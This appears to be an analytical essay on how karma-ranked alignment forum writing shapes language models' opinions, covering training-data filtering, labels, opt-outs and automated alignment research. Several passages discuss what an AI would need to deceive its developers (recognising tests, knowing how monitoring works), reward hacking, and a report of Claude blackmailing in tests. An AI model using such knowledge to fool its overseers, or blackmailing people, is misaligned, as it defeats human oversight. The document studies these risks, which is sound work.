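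A gap like that is useful because a model's answer could resemble only one group's. Kauk's question is less useful, since an answer of 10% could come from almost any source. CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II* gives the wording of the statements, including one that most current evidence of misalignment comes from models role-playing a misaligned AI. Testing a few dozen models on these statements would take an afternoon.

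They should also ask each question in reverse, so that a model that tends to say yes doesn't appear to hold an opinion. The human samples also need improvement. CaML's voters chose to take part, and CaML says they are probably more interested in animal welfare and the risk of extreme suffering than alignment researchers in general are. Neither group represents ordinary machine-learning researchers or the public.

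### Political opinions, from training text to answers

Researchers have traced models' political opinions to training data more thoroughly than their views on alignment. Ceron and colleagues counted left- and right-leaning documents in several training sets and found similar leanings across them. They also tested the models trained on those sets, using 239 statements from websites that help European voters choose a party, such as one on whether childcare should be free for at least three days a week. They presented each statement in 72 versions, some of them reversed, and collected 30 answers to each version, or 2,160 per statement.

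For the training text, a language model labelled sampled documents as supporting or opposing eight kinds of policy. With S supporting documents and O opposing ones, the stance of a dataset on a policy is:

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

If 60 documents support a policy and 20 oppose it, the stance is 0.5. The team then checked whether the policies a dataset favoured most were also the ones the model favoured most. The correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, averaged 0.88 across the models and datasets.

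Only Olmo 3 had public data for the later stages, so it is the one model that shows what post-training did.

| Olmo 3 data | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Correlation with the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Midtraining | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| Example conversations | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Preference pairs | 4.46 | 0.93 |

Political documents made up about 2.5% of the post-training data, compared with 5.4% of the pretraining sets, but they leaned further left. Stances in the example conversations were significantly stronger than in the pretraining sets on five of the eight policies. Even so, the model's opinions leaned the same way before and after post-training. Ceron and colleagues suggest that the match between the data and the model's answers is already established in pretraining.

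If opinions about alignment work in the same way, a view absorbed from the web could survive post-training, especially when nobody tries to remove it. But Olmo's post-training pushed its political views in the direction they already leaned. Training a model to sound balanced about AI risk would push against the web text, and the results on Olmo's politics don't show which influence would be stronger.

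The correlation is also limited evidence because it rests on eight policies and, as the researchers say, doesn't establish cause. Since the pretraining sets had nearly identical political profiles, a model's answers would probably match a dataset it had never seen almost as well as its own. The correlation therefore can't show where a model got an opinion. Finding the source is the main difficulty with LessWrong, because its arguments also appear in books, papers and newspapers. The results are least informative for the Pile, the dataset most dependent on Reddit votes. Pythia, the model trained on it, had the weakest match at 0.66, which was not statistically significant because so many of its answers were unusable.

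### A puzzle with a favourite answer on LessWrong

Newcomb's problem is an old puzzle in decision theory. You see a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and you can take both or only the closed one. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. LessWrong writers mostly favour taking only the closed box, or "one-boxing". Under causal decision theory, which is based only on what your choice can still affect, the right choice is to take both.

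According to the LessWrong post *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, the major models of early 2026 one-box. They may have learned this from the forum. But the post also describes a 2024 study by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, in which models were more likely to one-box if they were better at reasoning about decision theory or more capable in general. Better reasoners may find the forum's answer more convincing, or more capable models may have absorbed more of the forum.

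A newer test, DTBench, makes this easier to investigate. According to Epoch AI, it has 407 questions about such puzzles with objectively correct answers and 130 about a model's attitudes. Researchers could compare the attitudes of models that score equally well on the first set. If a model trained without forum posts favoured one-boxing as often as an equally able model trained with them, the forum would be an unlikely explanation for this preference.

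Post-training can change a model's opinions on this subject without presenting any argument. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports an experiment in which Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, was trained with reinforcement learning in games against copies of itself. In these games, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate. Afterwards, the model was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct, including when the question was abstract. A developer might therefore change a model's view of a disputed theory by accident while training it for something else.

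### Models that look up the literature

A model can also repeat a view it never learned in training if it finds the view while working on a task. The chatbot on AISafety.info does this when it answers questions from stored passages. Links and summaries probably give popular posts an advantage here as well.

Retrieval matters more now that models carry out alignment research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built teams of agents that try to fix one fault at a time, such as deception, power seeking or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in a small open model. Before any agent proposes a method, four "librarian" agents search the web, read papers and write a shared survey. Each entry explains an idea, when it should help, and the steps and settings needed to reproduce it.

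Five researcher agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey and can search further. Each picks a method, writes it up, trains the model for about half an hour and submits it for scoring. The agents post their results on their own forum, where a leaderboard ranks the methods by test score.

A survey shared by the whole team can spread the most common view in the literature, and the agents' methods were very similar. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that built on a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% used preference pairs. Chen and colleagues attribute this similarity to the dominant literature on each fault. Most of that literature is papers, which have no karma. But one of the tests for reward hacking came from a 2024 Alignment Forum post, so forum writing helped determine what counted as success.

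The agents did abandon a popular method when the numbers went against it. For each test, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Raising a score from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1. The overall result is the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of several tests, so a method that fails to improve even one of them gets zero. On jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers) and concealed uncertainty, the agents started with example answers and switched to preference pairs once those scored better, without first having to win an argument for the change.

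Agents can't correct their views this way on many of the forum's disputes. Nobody can run a half-hour test of whether a superhuman AI would hide its goals, so an agent asked about that can rely only on the survey, its training and its own reasoning. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to faults that existing tests can measure.

The survey seemed to help. In one run on sycophancy without the survey, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap, compared with 29.4% with it. Removing their shared forum cut the result from 23.3% to 17.1%, while removing internet access made no detectable difference. Each comparison used a single run, so these figures are only suggestive.

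Human guidance made less difference. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults those ideas covered, but the comparison favored the agents because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

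Some of this work already reaches commercial models. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. That version scored 65% on their alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. If models start to choose how their successors are trained, they could pass on an assumption they absorbed from the literature without forum users voting for it.

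### Models as judges of forum posts

Models can also judge posts in place of voters. In a project posted on the EA Forum, Alejandro Botas had models grade every fourth post since 2024 from 1 to 10 for the quality of its reasoning and evidence. Within the GPT-5 family, stronger models' grades correlated more closely with karma, and more careful instructions raised the correlation further. The correlation was about the same for posts written after the models' training data ended, so the models probably weren't recalling the posts' karma.

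Botas takes this as a sign that the grades track real quality to some extent. It could also mean that stronger models are better at guessing what the forum likes. Botas also acknowledges that the text of a post can reveal a well-known author. To tell these explanations apart, people from outside the forum would have to grade the same posts without seeing names or scores. If the models' grades matched the outsiders' grades more closely than karma did, they would add information that the votes lack.

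Karma is an imperfect target for a quality filter. *Improving Karma* reports a correlation of 0.47 between karma rankings and rankings from the EA Forum's Decade Review, in which members looked back at older posts. The calculation is rough because it gives the same arbitrary rank to every reviewed post missing from the karma list. Both rankings also come from the same community, so even a perfect match wouldn't show that the posts were right.

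Model judges have done fairly well compared with experts in other kinds of research, though some results overstate their performance. For *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 research proposals, and their scores had a correlation of 0.56. The three best model judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average, which the paper calls comparable. But an average is less noisy than one person's scores, so an equally good third expert should have a correlation of about 0.63 with it. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a model agreed with individual experts 68% of the time and the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time, but the model's figure had an uncertainty range of 54% to 80%.

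The choice of judge also matters. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three models' judgments with the majority view of human experts. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the majority 75% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 74%, and Claude 4 Sonnet 50%.

Writers have begun to use such judges before they publish. *Announcing RoastMyPost* (Gooen, 2025) introduced a tool that checks EA Forum and LessWrong posts for factual errors, fallacies and bad arithmetic. Botas's project led to a writing assistant whose AI reviewers look for qualities that correlate with karma. If many authors revise their drafts to satisfy these reviewers, new posts may become more like the ones voters already reward, and later models may train on them. Nobody seems to have measured whether this is happening.

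### Counting one opinion twice

Suppose a LessWrong reader asks a model whether a claim about alignment is true, and the model agrees with the forum. How much this agreement supports the claim depends on whether the model would have answered differently if the claim were false.

Say the reader starts undecided, at odds of 1 to 1, and thinks the forum's judgement favours the claim by 4 to 1. That gives a probability of 80%. If the model had reached its view independently and were just as reliable, the reader could multiply the two:

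1 × 4 × 4 = 16

Odds of 16 to 1 mean a probability of 94%. But if the model learned the claim from the forum, it would repeat the claim whether or not it was true, so its agreement leaves the odds at 4 to 1. Counting five such models as independent would raise the odds to 4,096 to 1 with no new evidence. The close agreement among Kauk's 241 models is weak evidence for the same reason, because they learned from much of the same text.

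Most real cases probably lie in between. If a model that has read the forum would agree with a claim 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false, its agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.5, raising them from 4 to 1 (80%) to 6 to 1 (86%). Nobody knows these percentages for questions about alignment, and they can't be inferred from how confident the model sounds.

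The forum's 4 to 1 ratio may have the same flaw, since its members influence each other. If a hundred people found the same essay convincing, their agreement doesn't amount to a hundred independent judgments.

### Asking for the other side

There are good reasons not to dismiss models' answers about alignment. A model trained on LessWrong was probably also trained on LeCun's interviews, sceptical newspaper columns and a great deal of ordinary machine-learning research. Its answers don't have to repeat the majority view, and a user can ask for the best objection to a claim, the assumption most likely to fail, or an experiment that would settle the matter.

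Double counting is less of a problem when a model gives reasons, because the user can check them. If the model points out a gap in an argument, the user can verify the gap even if the model learned about it from a forum comment. Asking a model for reasons is therefore often more useful than asking whether it agrees.

A model's objections may still be weaker than a real critic's. Some sceptics reject the whole framing and never write a point-by-point reply, and datasets that drop comments lose many of the replies that people did write. Field's (2025) survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. A model asked to argue for the first camp's view could easily use the second camp's vocabulary.

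In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues pushed agents away from the model's usual answers by letting them test a method only if another model judged it sufficiently novel. The agents' methods became more unusual than the human researchers' ideas, and they scored at least as well on the tests where the agents were trying to raise scores. In a separate audit of the trained models' behaviour, the unusual method did much better than the usual one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

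## Should alignment writing be filtered, balanced or labelled?

Users can ask a model for the best objection to a popular view, but the people who build its training data decide which objections it is trained on. They could leave out alignment writing, change the mix of opinions in it, or keep all of it and label each post with how readers received it.

### The case for leaving it out

The usual argument for excluding alignment writing is about the knowledge it contains more than the opinions. *The case for removing alignment and ML research*, a LessWrong post from the early days of ChatGPT, says that an AI would need to recognise tests, know which behaviour the testers want to see, and understand roughly how they inspect its internal workings in order to deceive its developers. An AI probably couldn't derive all of this from scratch, but researchers publish much of it.

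The post proposes dropping LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and arXiv's machine-learning papers from pretraining, which it says would remove about 80% of the dangerous material, as a rough guess. Developers would test a model intended to help with alignment research before it had this knowledge, then train it further on alignment research only if they were convinced it was safe. Even then, they would hold back details such as exact test procedures.

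One commenter thought removing entire sites was too crude, and suggested having a language model search for narrow topics, such as how developers test for deception. That would leave most of the forum's debates in the training data. Someone who had helped compile a collection of alignment writing replied that it could also serve as a list of what to remove.

Filtering out alignment writing has fairly weak support as a way to make models behave better, since adding examples of aligned AI worked much better. The case for filtering is stronger when the aim is to keep a model ignorant of particular techniques. Tice and colleagues think it may still be needed for detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, and they cite earlier work in which filtering left models deeply ignorant of chosen technical subjects.

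Keeping a model ignorant also has drawbacks. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Tice and colleagues' paper argued that a model that has never read about reward hacking may do it less often at first, but will be worse at recognising and correcting it once it starts. *Should we avoid talking about AI dangers*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that any AI smart enough to be dangerous can work out for itself that resources are useful. This is a good argument against trying to hide the general idea of seeking power, but a weaker one against hiding how a particular company's monitoring works, because a model can't deduce that from first principles.

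### Opt-outs, crawler rules and marker strings

One LessWrong member has asked the site to let authors withhold individual posts from training data by ticking a box before publishing. The site would then tell crawlers to skip the post, add a hidden marker to it, or put it behind a test that only humans can pass. The member accepted that models could still look the post up while working, but thought this less worrying because a model that reads about a trick during a task is more likely to mention it in its reasoning, where developers can catch it.

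The simplest tool is robots.txt, a file in which a website names the crawlers it doesn't want. According to *Keeping content out of AI training datasets*, a LessWrong post from about 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published the names of crawlers that sites can block this way. But compliance is voluntary, and a site may not learn of a new crawler until after it has visited. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), who studied such tools, note that few are designed to stop a determined, well-resourced scraper.

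A canary string is a long random code that an author puts in a document so that dataset builders can find and remove every copy. It works on sites the author doesn't control, and it survives when another site copies the whole page. But it only works if builders look for it. Claude and an early version of GPT-4 had reportedly learned the canary from BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, so their developers can't have removed every document that contained it. Pimentel, a LessWrong reader, pointed out that the method also fails when someone copies the text without the string.

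How much these failures matter depends on what the author wants. A commenter on *Should we exclude alignment research from AI training* distinguished between a strict requirement that no model see a text and a mild preference that models not train on it. Imperfect tools are fine for a mild preference, but a strict requirement calls for a barrier that would also keep out people, such as a login. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, on the EA Forum, goes further and suggests sending new ideas about how AI might cause harm only to those who can act on them. Researchers outside the main organisations would then lose access, and everyone would lose the forum's criticism of those ideas.

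### Popular posts are harder to withdraw

Copies are a particular problem for highly voted posts. Turner (2025) announced software for keeping datasets away from crawlers in *We Built a Tool to Protect Your Dataset From Simple Scrapers*. The announcement also appeared on a Swedish podcast site, in a feed called "LessWrong (30+ Karma)". The feed's name suggests that it leaves out posts with lower scores.

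Suppose writers opt out 100 popular and 100 unpopular LessWrong posts, and other sites hold copies of 60 of the popular posts and 20 of the unpopular ones. A crawler that skips LessWrong but visits the other sites still collects 80 posts, three quarters of them popular. The opt-out reduces the amount of forum text but increases the influence of votes on what remains.

Opt-outs could also leave a set of posts that is more optimistic about AI than the forum as a whole, because authors who worry most about AI are probably the most likely to opt out.

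### What LessWrong and the laboratories have done

*Should we exclude alignment research from AI training* reports that the robots.txt files of LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum didn't block any language model crawlers. As of late 2026, LessWrong doesn't seem to have announced a training opt-out. It has made the site easier for AI to use by adding an editor that lets an author's AI agent read and change a draft, according to *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*.

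No leading laboratory seems to have said whether it removes alignment forums from its pretraining data. Anthropic has reported that it addressed Claude's blackmail in tests by adding training text. Outsiders may get better at checking what companies collect. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) describes how to use unique markers to find out which crawlers supply data to which models.

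### Who decides what counts as balanced?

A builder who keeps alignment writing could add what the forums lack, such as essays by critics and later corrections. Once the builder has chosen a target balance, repeating posts can achieve it. If 800 posts support a claim and 200 oppose it, including each opposing post four times makes the two sides equal. But the model would then train on the same 200 posts repeatedly, and might learn their wording better than their arguments. Adding essays by other critics would be better, if they exist.

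Choosing the target ratio is harder. In CaML's polls, EA Forum voters and researchers disagreed about whether deceptive AIs will be able to fool interpretability tools. Matching the voters would require roughly five documents for the claim to every one against it, while matching the researchers would require about equal numbers. Machine-learning researchers outside the field might give a third ratio. Always using equal numbers wouldn't be neutral, because it would make a claim with overwhelming evidence look like an open question.

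The wording of corrections also matters. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents containing false claims, for example that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-metre gold at the 2024 Olympics. They asked 50 questions about each claim and counted how often the model treated it as true.

| Training documents | Answers that treat the claim as true |
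|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| Claim presented as true | 92.4% |
| Same, with warnings before and after that it is false | 88.6% |
| Same, with warnings and the correct facts | 39.9% |
| Denial in the same sentence ("Ed Sheeran did not win") | 0% and 7% |

The first four rows are averages over six claims, and the last gives the results for the two claims tested. The models interpreted the warnings correctly and mostly rejected the claims when the documents were in a prompt, but they didn't learn the warnings in training.

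Adding "the author no longer believes this" to the top of an old post may therefore have little effect. Adding a separate essay that denies the claim sentence by sentence should have more. One of the researchers recalled in a comment that when half the documents supported a false claim and half denied it directly, belief in the most far-fetched claims fell to nearly zero. Disputed claims about alignment are much more plausible than the claim about Sheeran's medal, so direct denials might reduce belief in them less.

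### Writing for future models

Groups outside the laboratories can also try to change the mix of training text by producing more of it. One such group, Hyperstition, supplied hundreds of thousands of stories about aligned AI for some of Tice and colleagues' experiments. The researchers also had language models write 14.9 million documents, totalling about 11 billion tokens, which is more than 100 times as much text as all the LessWrong posts in Harley-ml's dataset.

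Because text is cheap to produce in bulk, a company, government or campaign could do the same to instil its own views in a model. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that bad actors could use any method of shaping a model's values to instil their own. An outsider would still have to get the text past a laboratory's filters, but removing near-copies wouldn't catch millions of documents that make the same argument in different words.

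A LessWrong commenter suggested giving extra weight to an optimistic essay about AI by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, because so little good writing of that kind exists. Even if Anthropic did this with good intentions, its models would learn more of the company's own opinion of the technology it sells.

Votes offer some protection against a well-funded group flooding the dataset with machine-written essays. A thousand such essays are unlikely to earn much karma on a forum whose members have to read them first. A dataset builder who ignores votes entirely, to avoid favouring the consensus, makes flooding easier.

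### Keeping karma as a label

A builder could label each post with a short header giving its karma, date, number of comments and the result of any later review, instead of using karma to cut posts. The model then learns to predict the text given the label, a method researchers call conditional pretraining. Builders usually don't train the model to predict the label.

Suppose a dataset has 300 high-karma posts, of which 80% support some claim, and 700 low-karma posts, of which 50% do. A karma cutoff removes the second group, so 80% of the posts the model trains on support the claim. If the posts are instead labelled by karma, the model trains on both groups and can learn that support for the claim is more common in popular posts. This pattern does not show that the claim is true, because the labels record only what readers liked.

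If nobody gives the model a label when using it, the model has to average over both groups:

0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 50% = 59%

This is the same mix as in the unlabelled posts, so labels don't correct an imbalance among the people who write for the forum. They can also bring the cutoff back. A developer who always prompts the model with a high-karma label gets the 80% version, and can push it further. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, strengthened the effect of a label with this formula, in which P(x) is the probability of a continuation x without the label and P(x | label) is its probability with the label:

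new weight of x = P(x) × (P(x | label) / P(x))^γ

The label has no effect at γ = 0 and its normal effect at γ = 1. The researchers mostly used 1.5. If "supports the claim" and "opposes it" were the only two continuations, that setting would raise support from 80% to about 87% after the weights are rescaled to add up to 100%. A label designed to keep popularity separate from truth could therefore exaggerate the popular view.

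### Do models use labels?

Labels affect training. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's website name before its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest. A model trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well as a standard one trained on 240 billion. When prompted with Wikipedia's address, it was several times less likely to produce toxic output than a standard model prompted without an address. On one set of common-sense questions, it scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

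Labelling training text with quality scores, the labels most similar to karma, has had mixed results. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and averaged each model's scores across nine tests. The average without labels was 46.7.

| Label | Placed before the text | Placed after the text |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
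| Quality score in three levels | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality score in steps of 0.1 | 47.3 | 46.8 |

The finer score helped when it came first, and the model trained with it matched the ordinary model's final result after only 60 billion tokens. This suggests recording karma as a number rather than as "high" or "low". In the second column, the model did have to predict the label. Predicting karma would train a model to guess what forum readers like, which is a poor choice for a builder who wants to limit those readers' influence.

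Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), which used artificial grammars, found that labels made models worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt.

None of these experiments tested whether a label changes what a model believes. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, came closer. They trained a model on statements about who code names referred to, each marked with one of two meaningless tags. Statements with the first tag agreed with the other training text, and statements with the second contradicted it. When the model trained on new statements, it absorbed more of those with the first tag. The effect was small, and the team couldn't explain why, on one test, a tag the model had never seen did even better than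 the first tag.

The model in that experiment learned to give more weight to tagged text because other text agreed with it. Other forum posts might agree with high-karma posts because those posts are right, or because members repeat them. These two cases are hard to distinguish in training when the question is unsettled, so a karma label might lead a model to give more weight to the forum's consensus. This is an inference, since nobody seems to have tried it with karma.

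Mayne and colleagues' results are a more direct warning about labelling. Besides calling claims false, they tried labelling them as fiction or giving them a 3% chance of being true, and the models' belief in them still rose above 97%. They suspect that it is easier for a model to store a claim as true than with a qualification. With extra training examples, they could get a model to fit the documents and still deny the claim, but the denial faded when training continued without those examples.

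Their models learned each claim from a concentrated set of documents after pretraining, and labels might work better if they appeared in the training data on many subjects from the start. Familiar wording may also help. *gabeorosan's Shortform* reported that naming a known fiction author or quoting an expert's denial reduced belief much more than simply stating that the document was false. For an alignment post, "critics replied that the experiment had no control group" may therefore be a better label than "disputed".

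### Advice for dataset builders

Anyone who uses a karma cutoff should publish it, along with the date of the scores and whether they come from LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. A description like "selected posts" doesn't give another researcher enough information to repeat the selection. Dataset builders should also release the scores of the posts they removed, so that others can try a different cutoff.

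They should then report what the cutoff removes, by year, length, author and, for a few disputed claims, by side. A simple measure is the ratio of the two sides' survival rates:

R = (share of supporting posts kept) / (share of opposing posts kept)

If the cutoff keeps 200 of 800 supporting posts and 40 of 200 opposing ones, R is 25% / 20%, or 1.25. A value near 1 means the cutoff left the balance roughly unchanged. A higher value is a reason to check whether voters were biased, but doesn't prove that they were.

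The dataset should include replies, even those with low scores, and keep each one attached to the post it answers. If a length limit rules out including them all, a builder could keep the highest-scoring reply overall and the highest-scoring reply that disagrees with the post.

The last step is to train copies of a small model on the same number of tokens, each from a different set: all the posts, the posts above the cutoff, a random selection of the same size, and all the posts with karma labels. The random selection shows how much of any change comes from having fewer posts. Builders then ask each model about old forum forecasts whose outcomes are now known, including whether each forecast was popular at the time and whether it turned out to be right. If the labelled model is better at judging popularity but also calls more of the popular forecasts that were wrong correct, it has learned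 to treat karma as evidence of truth.
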